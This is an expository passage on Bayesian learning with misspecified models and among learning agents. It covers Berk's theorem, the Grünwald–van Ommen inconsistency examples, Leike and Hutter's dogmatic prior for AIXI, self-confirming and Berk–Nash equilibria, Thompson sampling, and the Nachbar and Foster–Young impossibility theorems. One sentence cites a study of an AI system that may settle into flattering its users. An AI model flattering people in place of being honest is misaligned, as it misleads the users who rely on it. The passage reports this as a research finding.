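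Berk's theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from a single distribution, and it strongly restricts the likelihoods and the set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger sets of hypotheses, with conditions on the size of the set and on the prior weight near the best hypothesis. Shalizi extended it to observations that depend on one another. That proof requires, among other things, that the average log likelihood per observation converges for each hypothesis. It also requires the prior to suit the process that produces the data, which a designer who does not know that process cannot check in advance. Shalizi saw no way to guarantee convergence from conditions on the prior alone.

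Shalizi's paper also shows that if the best hypothesis has a small enough divergence from the truth, the learner's forecasts end up close to the truth. Most useful statistics relies on something like this, since hardly any model is exactly right.

If several hypotheses are equally near the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a learner who thinks a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, when it is fair. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 percent by four, and each extra tail divides them by four. After 10,000 flips, there is about a one-in-three chance that heads or tails leads by 100 or more, which would give the learner odds of more than 10^60 to 1 for a hypothesis no closer to the truth than the other. Since the lead keeps switching between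 heads and tails, the learner will later be just as sure of the other hypothesis. Letting the learner consider every bias between 20 and 80 percent solves the problem here, because that range includes the truth.

### Three sequences of coin flips

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares three sequences to motivate infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that represents a belief as a set of probability distributions. In each case the learner, like the Matcher, assumes the sequence comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias and forecasts using Laplace's rule.

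If the flips come from a biased coin, the estimate converges to the bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it converges to one half, as the Matcher's does, because no other fixed bias fits the sequence better. In the alternating case, the average log likelihood of each bias converges, as Shalizi's condition requires. Berk's theorem does not apply because the flips aren't independent draws.

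The third sequence consists of runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The estimate is 0.67 after 7 flips, 0.35 after 15, 0.67 after 31 and 0.34 after 63. It keeps swinging between about two thirds and one third forever, because each new run is longer than all the earlier ones combined. The posterior still narrows. After 1,048,575 flips, the learner is practically certain that the bias is within 0.002 of one third, and after another 1,048,576 flips it is just as certain about two thirds. No hypothesis remains the nearest, because the best-fitting bias and the average log likelihood keep changing.

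At the start of each run the learner favours the wrong side, and it takes about a third of the run to switch. By the millionth flip it has made some 350,000 wrong guesses, while someone who always guessed the side that came up last would have made about twenty. A coin wouldn't produce such a sequence, but an agent might, such as a thief who steals until the robot expects theft and then stays away until it no longer does. The phases would get longer because the robot's growing record would make it slower to change its beliefs.

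### A regression that gets worse with more hypotheses

The posterior can also take far too long to find the nearest hypothesis, even when the learner has no opponent. Grünwald and van Ommen tested Bayesian linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, called covariates. In their data, the quantity depended on the first four covariates, each with a weight of 0.1, plus random noise. The learner had models that used none of the covariates, the first one, the first two and so on up to 50, or up to 100 in a second version, so one of its models used exactly the right four.

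Every model on the list made one false assumption, that the noise was equally strong at all data points. A coin flip decided whether each point was an ordinary noisy one or had all its values set to zero, with no noise. The zero points look harmless because they lie exactly on the line the learner is supposed to find.

In a comparison experiment where the assumption was true, Bayesian inference did very well, and offering 100 covariates instead of 50 made practically no difference. Over 30 runs with the zero points, the learner favoured models with too many covariates. Its average squared error over the first hundred points was about three times that of the best model, and it underestimated its errors. It recovered with enough data, but took longer with 100 covariates than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited supply of covariates.

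The false assumption does damage because it links the noisy points to the zero points. An irrelevant covariate can always fit a little of the noise at the noisy points. The model then lowers its noise estimate everywhere, which raises its likelihood at the zero points, where there is no noise. Many overcomplicated models gain likelihood this way, and the learner's forecast is an average of them. That average has a better log loss than the best single model, so it does well by the standard that Bayes' rule rewards. But its squared error, which is what the user cared about, is poor.

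Grünwald and van Ommen repair this by raising each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the learner update more slowly. They choose the power by testing how well individual hypotheses from the posterior predict the next point. This brought the learner close to the best model in both versions. They admit that their example was "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. The result is still a problem for a designer who hopes to make up for a missing hypothesis by adding many others, because the extra models were harmless only when the truth was among the hypotheses. The repair also doesn't help a hypothesis with a prior of zero, because its probability stays at zero whatever the power.

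### An opponent who reverses every guess

Even when every hypothesis is false, a learner's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of that hypothesis. The proof doesn't assume that the hypothesis is true, so the bound holds for any data, even data that an opponent has chosen. However, the bound can be of little use, as the Matcher in matching pennies shows.

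As before, the Matcher assumes its opponent is a coin, and the opponent always shows the side the Matcher does not. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio after each round for the hypothesis "the opponent plays against my forecast" over the coin hypothesis.

| Round | Matcher's probability for heads | Matcher shows | Opponent shows | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | tails | 2 |
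| 2 | 1/3 | tails | heads | 6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | tails | 12 |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | heads | 30 |
| 20 | 10/21 | tails | heads | 3,879,876 |

The hypothesis in the last column predicts each of the opponent's moves with certainty, so every round divides its odds by the probability that the coin model gave to the move. After 20 rounds, a prior of one in a million has grown to odds of about 3.9 to 1 in favour, while a prior of zero is still zero.

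The Matcher puts its chance of winning at one half in the odd rounds and slightly higher in the even ones, so it expects to be about 1.2 pennies ahead after 20 rounds. Instead it loses every round and ends 20 pennies behind. Under its own predictions, the chance of losing all 20 rounds was about one in 3.9 million. It never calculates this, because only the number of heads affects its posterior, and ten heads in 20 rounds is the number expected from a fair coin.

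The Matcher forecasts well by the standards of the theorems. Its estimate approaches one half, the bias with the least divergence from an alternating sequence, and its total log loss after 20 rounds is 15.2, against 13.9 for a constant forecast of one half. But when the two sides are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the forecast decides which side the Matcher shows, and the opponent needs to know only which side that is. Misspecified learners can also lose steadily when nobody is trying to beat them. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) prove that in a simple model of an asset market, a Bayesian investor whose prior omits the true distribution sees its share of the wealth go to zero if it competes with a learner whose average shortfall against the best fixed investment rule goes to zero.

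A Matcher that has come to believe in its opponent still has to decide how to play. "The opponent plays against my forecast" could mean that the opponent reverses whichever side is more likely under the coin model, in which case the Matcher can win every round by showing the less likely side. It could also mean that the opponent reverses whatever the Matcher shows. Then every predictable rule loses, and the Matcher can do no better than choose at random and break even. In all 20 rounds the Matcher has shown the side that was more likely under its coin model, so both readings predict the same moves, and the Matcher has to play differently to find out which is right.

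## Why can acting on a false belief hide the evidence against it?

The Matcher has to play differently to find out what kind of opponent it faces, but a learner that acts on its beliefs may see no reason to. An agent observes results only for the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes an alternative is bad, it avoids that alternative and so observes nothing that could correct the belief. This can happen even when the agent gives the truth a substantial prior probability.

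Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.5 a day by avoiding the north aisle, and a route through the aisle would actually earn it 1 a day. The robot gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that someone in the aisle will disable it the first time it enters, after which it would never earn anything again, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the aisle is safe. It therefore expects 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 a day from the route through the aisle, and stays out. While it stays out, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 every day. After ten years the robot still gives the false hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and it has earned half of what it could have.

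### Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a belief of this kind can trap even a learner with unlimited computing power and an enormous hypothesis class. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of all environments that a program could simulate. Each environment has a positive weight, and simpler ones usually have more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what a learner could achieve without limits on computation.

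The proof starts with an ordinary mixture, M, and any computable policy π, however foolish. Leike and Hutter then define a punishing environment. As long as every action has agreed with π, this environment produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as M. After the first action that departs from π, the reward is always 0. The punishing environment is computable in the sense the theory requires, so it is already in AIXI's hypothesis class, and a prior can give it a very large weight.

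The new prior weights the punishing environment and M in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, both assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the ratio never changes. Deviating from π is worth 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 under M, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. The weighted average is at most ε/(1 + ε). Following π is worth the same under both, so the agent keeps to π as long as it expects π to yield a reward of more than ε per step. If ε is 1/9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, as they are for the robot, and deviating is worth at most 0.1. The agent then deviates only if its experience leads it to expect about 0.1 or less from π, because it has little to lose.

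Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to an arbitrary ideology for fear of "going to hell", their phrase for receiving a reward of 0 forever. They use the term more narrowly than usual. The prior gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, so it obeys Cromwell's rule. It is still dogmatic in effect because the agent never sees the evidence that would raise the low probability it assigns to deviation being safe.

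The ln(1/w) bound limits how much a bad prior can add to a forecaster's log loss, but not how much it can reduce an agent's reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI copies π and averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory formal test that excludes it. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language that defines how simple each environment is. A test might require that this language and a standard one can imitate each other with short extra programs. The dogmatic language does well on this test if π is simple, and with ε at 1/9 it needs only four extra bits to imitate the standard language. The prior also looks less contrived when the environment contains other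 agents, since people make threats and some of them are bluffing.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists had already described this trap for agents who interact. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines such an equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about what would follow a move that nobody makes can be wrong, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires those to be correct too.

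Suppose a trader can pay £1 to send an offer to a stranger and would gain £5 if the stranger accepted. The stranger would accept, so sending the offer is worth £4. But the trader puts the chance of acceptance at 10 percent, so expects to lose 50p by sending it (0.1 × £5 − £1 = −£0.50). The trader therefore sends nothing, the stranger has nothing to accept, and each day passes without a trade, as the trader predicted. These strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because a trader who knew the stranger's strategy would send the offer.

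Levine and Fudenberg also looked for conditions under which the two kinds of equilibrium lead to the same outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, gave a counterexample to one of their theorems on this question.

Sometimes the agent does have evidence about the alternative, but the evidence is misleading. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, imagine two countries that can each grant a monopoly to a foreign investor. A unit of investment generates 3 units of welfare under a monopoly (1 for the country and 2 for the investor) and 4 under competition (3 and 1). One time in ten, exactly one of the countries refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves all its money to the other. An agency that studies the record finds that a country generates no welfare when it refuses and a little over 3 units when it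 grants the monopoly, so it recommends monopolies everywhere. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both and each would generate 4, but the record contains no such case. The data mislead the agency because the investor responds to the difference between the two countries' policies, and a model that links each country's investment only to its own policy omits this.

Fudenberg and Levine also give evidence from experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders who reject a low offer know they are losing money, but proposers lose money without knowing it, because they never find out which lower offers responders would have accepted. In the experiments they analysed, the proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing ones.

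A patient agent has more reason to experiment, because it can use what it learns for longer. To see how much patience helps, Fudenberg and Levine simulated an agent that chooses between a familiar action, which always pays 0, and a new one, which pays +1 or −1. The discount factor, δ, is what a reward of 1 in the next round is worth to the agent now. The table gives the δ-weighted share of time the agent spends on the action that is really better.

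| Expected payoff of the new action | True average payoff | Share if δ = 0.5 | Share if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that overestimates the new action tries it and eventually discovers its mistake, but one that underestimates it may never try it. In the last row, even the patient agent learns nothing, although it has more to gain than in the row above.

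Some false beliefs survive even among very patient people. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), by the same two economists, takes its example from the Code of Hammurabi. Under one of its laws, an accused man had to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house, and if he escaped unhurt, his accuser was put to death. This deters false accusations only if people believe that the innocent survive the river. Teaching children that lightning strikes criminals would not work as well, because patient young people would commit a few crimes and discover that it doesn't. To test the belief about the river, someone would have to make a false accusation, which is possible only after a crime. If crime is rare, accusers could seldom use what they learned, so even patient ones do not run the test.

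### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's beliefs fit what that player sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to players whose hypotheses may all be wrong. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given the player's belief, and that belief gives probability one to the hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the outcomes the strategies actually produce. The condition on beliefs is the one in Berk's theorem, except that the data now depend on what the players do. If the hypothesis class contains the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. Esponda and Pouzo prove that when players maximise their immediate payoff, their behaviour can settle only into a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

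One of their cases concerns a buyer who overlooks what sellers know. Sellers ask more for better goods, but every hypothesis in the buyer's class treats the asking price and the value as unrelated. The buyer bids without seeing the asking price, gets the item if the seller asks no more than the bid, and learns its value only after buying it. Suppose asking prices are spread evenly from £0 to £100 and each item is worth £25 more to the buyer than the seller asks. The best bid is £25, which gains £3.13 per attempt on average.

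A buyer who bids £25 gets items worth £37.50 on average and assumes that the items it missed are worth the same. If that were true, the best bid would be half the average value, so the buyer lowers its bid to £18.75. It now gets only the cheaper items, which are worth about £34 on average, and it lowers the bid again. The bid settles at £16.67, where the items are worth £33.33 on average and the buyer sees no reason to change. Its average gain has fallen to £2.78.

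The buyer would do worse with more data. If it could see the value of every item, including those it failed to buy, it would find an average of £75 and bid £37.50, which gains only £2.34 per attempt. None of the buyer's hypotheses includes a seller who knows what the goods are worth, so with the extra data it would only switch to a different wrong hypothesis.

A wrong model can also make several kinds of behaviour stable. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an AI system that can either flatter its users or be honest with them. If the system's model is correct, exactly one of these behaviours is stable for any given rewards, unless both are equally rewarding. If the model is wrong, both may be stable, or neither. When neither is stable, the system can switch between them.

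### A correct model and too little variation

An agent can get stuck without a threat, a bad model or a prior that gives anything zero weight. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a firm that chooses how much to advertise, x, and then observes sales of α + βx plus random noise. The firm knows that sales have this form but not the two numbers, and its prior puts some weight near every possible pair. If advertising costs x²/2, the best choice of x is β. (In this model x can be negative, because it measures a shift from a neutral budget.)

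Suppose that α and β are both 1, but the firm believes that α is 1.25 and β is 0.5. It chooses x = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Actual sales also average 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so nothing surprises the firm.

The firm has to vary x to tell α and β apart. It varies x slightly, because noise in the sales figures keeps shifting its estimates. But the information each observation adds about β is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the current x and the past average. A small gap changes the estimate only a little, so the next gap tends to be smaller still. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gaps shrink fast enough to keep the total information finite. For almost every true pair of numbers, the firm's estimate of β settles on a wrong value with probability one.

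That firm looks only at its next payoff. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that a firm that plans ahead and experiments exactly as much as is worthwhile still ends up with a wrong estimate, for every discount factor below one. In one set of simulations, with a discount factor of 0.6, the firm started with an estimate of 0.5 for β and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it considered the true value of 1 quite plausible. After 1,000 periods, the median estimate over 256 runs was 0.53. A firm that sets x at that level earns about 7 percent less than it could.

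This Bayesian firm is certain it will not reach the truth, because it knows its own policy and can work out that the policy will never produce enough information. Belot's complaint that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth therefore does not apply to it. However, the model contains no other agents, and Kaji and colleagues point out that outside data, compulsory experiments or competitors' actions could change the result.

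### Thompson sampling

The standard remedy is to make the agent explore, which means trying actions that its current beliefs don't favour. An agent using Thompson sampling explores by drawing one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acting as if that hypothesis were true. It does this for a while, because some plans yield reward only after several steps, then updates on what it has seen and draws again.

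If the warehouse robot uses Thompson sampling, each draw has a 10 percent chance of picking the safe-aisle hypothesis, which sends the robot in. The robot enters after ten draws on average, and the chance that it is still outside after 44 draws is less than 1 percent. Once it goes in and earns 1, the rival hypothesis, which predicted 0, drops to probability zero, and the robot uses the better route from then on.

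Leike (2016) proves a general version of this in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If the true environment belongs to a known countable class and has positive prior weight, the value of the Thompson sampler's policy converges to the value of the optimal policy, a property called asymptotic optimality. A dogmatic prior of Leike and Hutter's kind can delay this convergence but cannot prevent it.

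By its own beliefs, however, the robot makes a mistake each time it explores, because it gives up a sure 0.5 a day for an expected 0.1. Kaji and colleagues find the same conflict for the advertising firm. If the firm discounts the future at all, no strategy with a positive chance of learning the true β is optimal for it. Only an infinitely patient firm, which cares about its average payoff over an endless future, can learn the truth without lowering that average. A designer who wants an ordinary, impatient Bayesian agent to keep exploring therefore has to build that in, and cannot count on the agent to choose it.

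### Where exploration fails

A Thompson sampler never draws a hypothesis with probability zero. If the robot had completely ruled out that the aisle was safe, it would never go in. The buyer would never draw a hypothesis in which sellers know what their goods are worth. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) examines a Thompson sampler with two wrong models, each of which recommends a different action. When the results of each action favour the model that recommends it, the sampler eventually settles on one model permanently, and which one depends on chance.

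Random draws can still help an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong. Suppose the Matcher draws a bias for its supposed coin before every round and shows the side the bias favours. Its opponent knows the Matcher's posterior but not the draw, and shows whichever side the Matcher is less likely to show. Over 20 rounds the Matcher now loses about 2.7 pennies on average, instead of 20. It does better only because it is hard to predict, and it still believes it is playing against a coin.

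The other difficulty is that some mistakes are permanent. Suppose somebody really is waiting in the north aisle. A robot that maximises its expected reward stays out and earns 0.5 a day for ever. A Thompson-sampling robot also learns nothing while it stays out, so every draw has the same 10 percent chance of sending it in. Eventually it enters and earns nothing from then on.

This outcome is consistent with Leike's theorem, because asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation, and a disabled robot has no better policy. Leike and Hutter had already observed that an agent can meet this kind of standard by walking into traps. Regret is stricter here because it compares the robot with one that stayed out, and the robot's regret grows by 0.5 a day. To prove that a Thompson sampler's average regret goes to zero, Leike has to assume that the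 agent can recover from its mistakes.

Mistakes with other agents are often hard to undo. A business partner who leaves for good after one breach of trust is a punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's sense, and a partner who only threatens to leave looks the same until someone tests the threat. Given the robot's figures, entering the aisle is worth the risk only if the robot thinks the aisle is more likely to be safe than not.

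It would be safer for the robot to watch another robot go through the aisle first. But it can learn from this only if it assumes that whatever is in the aisle would affect both robots in the same way. That is a fair assumption about a hole in the floor, but a person might let the other robot pass and wait for this one.

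## Why are other learning agents so hard to include in a prior?

A person who lets one robot pass and waits for another is acting on beliefs about the second robot, and may revise them if that robot changes its route. The second robot is then trying to learn about someone who is learning about it. Game theorists took up this problem in earnest in the early 1990s. Their main positive result is that such learners will come to predict one another if none of them has ruled out what the others actually do. Much of the later research is about how learners could meet that condition without someone coordinating their beliefs in advance.

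### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, imagine players who repeat the same game forever and see every move. Each player knows their own payoffs but may not know anyone else's. Each starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using. A strategy covers the entire repeated game, so it includes how an opponent will respond to whatever happens, and therefore how the opponent learns. Each player plays a best response to their belief and values future payoffs somewhat less than present ones.

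The demanding condition is absolute continuity, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. No player may assign zero probability to anything that has positive probability under the strategies the players actually use. A grain of truth about the others' strategies is again enough. Play then approaches equilibrium, in the sense that for any ε > 0, with probability one, there comes a time after which the players behave within ε of how they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

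The proof has two steps, which Meulemans and colleagues set out separately. First, absolute continuity lets the players' beliefs merge with the truth, so each player's forecast of all future play becomes accurate. Each player is then best responding to nearly correct beliefs about what will happen, which is close to a self-confirming equilibrium, but their beliefs about moves that nobody makes may still be badly wrong. In the second step, wherever a player wrongly expects a certain reaction to a move they never make, Kalai and Lehrer alter the opponent's strategy so that the opponent would react that way. The alteration affects only situations that never arise, so the course of play stays the same, but each strategy is now nearly a best response to the others.

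The trader who never sends an offer shows how modest this conclusion is. The stranger would accept any offer, but the trader puts the chance of acceptance at 10 percent. If the stranger were replaced by one who would accept one offer in ten, nothing observable would change, because the trader sends no offers. The new pair of strategies would be a Nash equilibrium. The trader's behaviour therefore counts as equilibrium play, even though the trader is missing a gain of £4 a day with the real stranger. Kalai and Lehrer's players can get stuck in a similar way, for instance by cooperating forever out of fear of a punishment that the other player would never carry out.

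The theorem also doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will approach. A repeated game can have a great many, and play may drift from one to another. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed that over an infinite game the players may never approach an exact equilibrium. In Levy's six-player example, a tiny error in the players' beliefs about one of them makes four others stray from even odds by a much larger amount. The errors shrink fast enough for the beliefs to contain a grain of truth, but the deviations shrink so slowly that the infinite course of play has probability zero under every exact equilibrium. Over any fixed number of rounds, however, play does approach that of exact equilibria.

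### A class that contains its own best responses

To apply the theorem, a designer needs a set of strategies wide enough to include what a player will actually do when that player holds beliefs about the same set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain a small example that Kalai and Lehrer gave. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

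| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The strategy g_t cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever. If either player defects earlier, g_t defects in every later round, which is why game theorists call it a grim trigger. The class contains g_0, g_1, g_2 and so on, together with g_∞, which never defects first.

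Suppose a player is certain that the other uses one of these strategies but doesn't know which. Once anyone has defected, the other will defect in every later round, and the best reply is to do the same. Before that, the player only has to decide when to defect first, and every choice is itself a grim trigger. So whatever the player's prior over the class, a best response lies in the class, and if both players give every g_t some weight, each has a grain of truth about the other.

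Suppose each player gives probability 1/2 to g_∞, 1/4 to g_0, 1/8 to g_1 and so on, and a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. Defecting in the first round has an expected value of 13 (4 in that round and 9 from the rest of the game), while cooperating for as long as the other player does has an expected value of about 20.5. Both players therefore cooperate, and each round of cooperation rules out another strategy that would have defected. After ten rounds, each is 99.9 percent sure the other will never defect first, and both are right. A more suspicious player, who was almost sure of facing g_9, might plan to defect one round earlier, but that plan is g_8, and the opponent's prior gives it some weight too.

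The class works because it is so narrow. It gives zero probability to an opponent who forgives a defection after a few rounds, or who alternates between cooperating and defecting, and it suits only this one game, which both players know. Finding a large class with the same property is what Wyeth and colleagues call the grain of truth problem. They solve it with reflective oracles, idealised devices that programs can consult about one another's behaviour.

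### Two players who each take the other for a coin

The Matcher in matching pennies lost every round to an opponent who knew its rule, but it might do better against a player no cleverer than itself. Nachbar (2003) introduces the obstacle with such a case in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, where both players are Bayesians and each is certain that the other plays like a coin of fixed but unknown bias.

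Suppose both start with a uniform prior and show heads when they are indifferent. The Matcher shows three heads, then seven tails, eleven heads and fifteen tails. The Mismatcher shows one head, five tails, nine heads and thirteen tails. The runs keep getting longer because, as the record grows, it takes more rounds to reverse the majority. The runs are visible in the record, but the players only count heads and tails, so each slowly becomes convinced that the other is a fair coin.

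These beliefs give probability zero to the kind of strategy that both players use. Each player's best response is to look at the other's record and show whichever side is favourable, which no coin does. Nachbar compares this to each player feeling sure of being the cleverer of the two. The beliefs are reasonable in other ways. Neither player has ruled out any bias, both consider the same set of possibilities, and if either really were a coin, the other would learn its bias.

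A smaller set of possibilities leads to a worse result. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, lets each player consider only three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin. The Matcher's obvious best response is to keep showing whatever side the Mismatcher showed in the first round. The Mismatcher's is to keep showing the opposite of the Matcher's first move. Suppose both show heads in the first round. The Matcher then shows heads in every later round, and the Mismatcher shows tails. After the second round, the Matcher has seen both sides, so the only hypothesis it has left is the fair coin. Every choice is equally good against a fair coin, so it has no reason to change. It loses every round after the first, while certain that it has an even chance of winning the next.

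Adding more strategies to the prior does not solve the problem. If the prior covers every strategy that depends only on the last k rounds, the player still learns from the whole record, so its own best response depends on more than k rounds and falls outside the set. Raising k makes the best response more complicated too, so it remains outside. A prior over every possible strategy would include the best response, but no such prior lets the player learn to predict them all, because for any forecasting rule there is a strategy that does whatever the rule considers less likely.

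### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar proved that this difficulty is general. For each player, take a set of strategies that the player might use and that the opponent regards as possible. One would like these sets to satisfy three conditions, given the players' beliefs:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from their sets, each player's forecasts for the next round come as close as one likes to the true probabilities, except in a vanishing share of rounds.
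- Consistency: each player's set contains a best response to that player's belief, or a strategy as close to one as one likes. The response has to remain good in every situation that the player believes could arise.
- Caution and symmetry: if one player's set contains a strategy without randomisation (a pure strategy), the other's set contains its simple variants, which go through the same steps and then relabel the resulting move, for instance by swapping heads and tails. If a set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a pure one that always picks a move to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.

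Any standard limit on complexity satisfies the third condition if it applies equally to both players. For example, both players could be limited to strategies with a memory of k rounds, or to strategies that a computer program can carry out. Yet for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all three conditions.

The argument depends on what Nachbar calls an evil twin. In matching pennies it goes like this:

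1. Take any pure strategy s in the Matcher's set, however clever.
2. By caution and symmetry, the Mismatcher's set contains a strategy that works through the same steps as s in every round and then shows the opposite side. This is the evil twin of s.
3. Suppose that the Matcher plays s and the Mismatcher happens to play the twin. By learnability, the Matcher comes to predict the twin's moves almost perfectly, in nearly every round.
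4. The Matcher now expects to see the side that s does not show. If it sticks to s, it expects to lose about a penny a round, when it could toss a coin and break even.
5. The Matcher's belief allows for this situation, so a best response to that belief would not go on losing in it. Therefore s is not a best response.
6. Since s could be any pure strategy in the set, none of them is a best response. Nor is any strategy in the set that randomises. If one were, every pure strategy it mixes would also be a best response, and caution ensures that at least one of those is in the set.

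The Matcher's best response must therefore lie outside its set, which violates consistency. The same argument applies to the Mismatcher, whose strategies have evil twins in the Matcher's set. In a game where both players want to show different sides, the evil twin of a strategy is an exact copy of it rather than a reversal.

However patient the players are, the theorem covers games in which the most a player can guarantee with a single fixed move is less than the player could get by responding optimally to the opponent's most harmful mixture of moves. In matching pennies, these amounts are −1 and 0. Rock–paper–scissors and many coordination games, in which the players gain by fitting their choices together, also qualify. If the players care little enough about the future, the theorem extends to every game in which neither player has a move that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever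 the other does. It doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is such a move.

The conflict remains even if players settle for a nearly best response, as long as the permitted shortfall is small enough. Nachbar's earlier paper left this largely open for players who also randomise, and his later paper shows that it holds for them too.

The conclusion is narrower than "Bayesians cannot learn about one another". For instance, players who start with correct beliefs about a Nash equilibrium satisfy learnability and consistency. But this assumes they are already coordinated, and their beliefs leave out obvious variants of the other player's strategy. Players with inconsistent beliefs can also do well. As the survey article *Belief Learning* points out, two players who model each other as coins and aim only for a nearly best response approach equilibrium in matching pennies. They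 randomise when the options are almost equally good, so they end up behaving much like fair coins. But Nachbar notes that in some games with more than two moves, players who hold such beliefs and always choose an exact best response fall into cycles that an observer would notice but they don't.

The theorem does mean that a designer cannot assume a learner's prior includes the strategy of an opponent that is a similar learner just because the prior includes every strategy up to some level of complexity.

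### When no prior helps

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved a result that assumes only that players base their forecasts on observed moves and choose optimally given those forecasts. It makes no assumption about the players' priors and does not even require them to be Bayesians.

In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for prizes. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B shows heads. Each player knows how much they like each prize but not how much the other does. Their tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range before the first day and never change.

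Suppose that B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and A expects tails on the eleventh. A wants to match, so A will certainly show tails. If B is also a good predictor, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Whenever the two forecasts lead both players to a definite choice, one player loses because they gave considerable probability to a move that the other was certain not to make. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises.

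But a strict optimiser randomises only if both options are exactly equally good. Suppose that B, going by the record, gives A a probability of 0.127 of showing heads. B is then indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake)

where u is B's utility for each outcome. The left side is the value of showing heads and the right side that of showing tails. If buying any prize costs B one unit and a bag of chips is worth one unit, the left side is 0.746, and B is indifferent only if a coke is worth 1.619/0.127, or about 12.75 units. At a slightly lower value B is certain to show heads, and at a slightly higher one B is certain to show tails.

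The probability that B's randomly drawn taste is exactly the required one is zero. A different record would lead to a different forecast, and so to a different required taste, but there are only countably many finite records, so the probability that B's taste fits any of them is still zero. The same is true of A. Neither player therefore ever randomises, so in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

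Foster and Young credit the economist James Jordan with first using this kind of argument, for players who consider only the current round. They extend it to players who plan ahead, which is harder because patient players might follow elaborate conditional plans. They show that if both players forecast well for long enough, neither can expect to gain much from the other, since one player's gain is roughly the other's loss. Both must then randomise for many rounds in a row, because a player who favoured heads or tails too strongly could be exploited. But a player will randomise for that long only if they are indifferent between a long run of heads and a long run of tails, which again requires an exact coincidence of tastes.

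The theorem covers two-player games that are close to zero-sum and in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their moves. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young show that this failure has a positive probability in any other finite game if normally distributed errors affect the payoffs.

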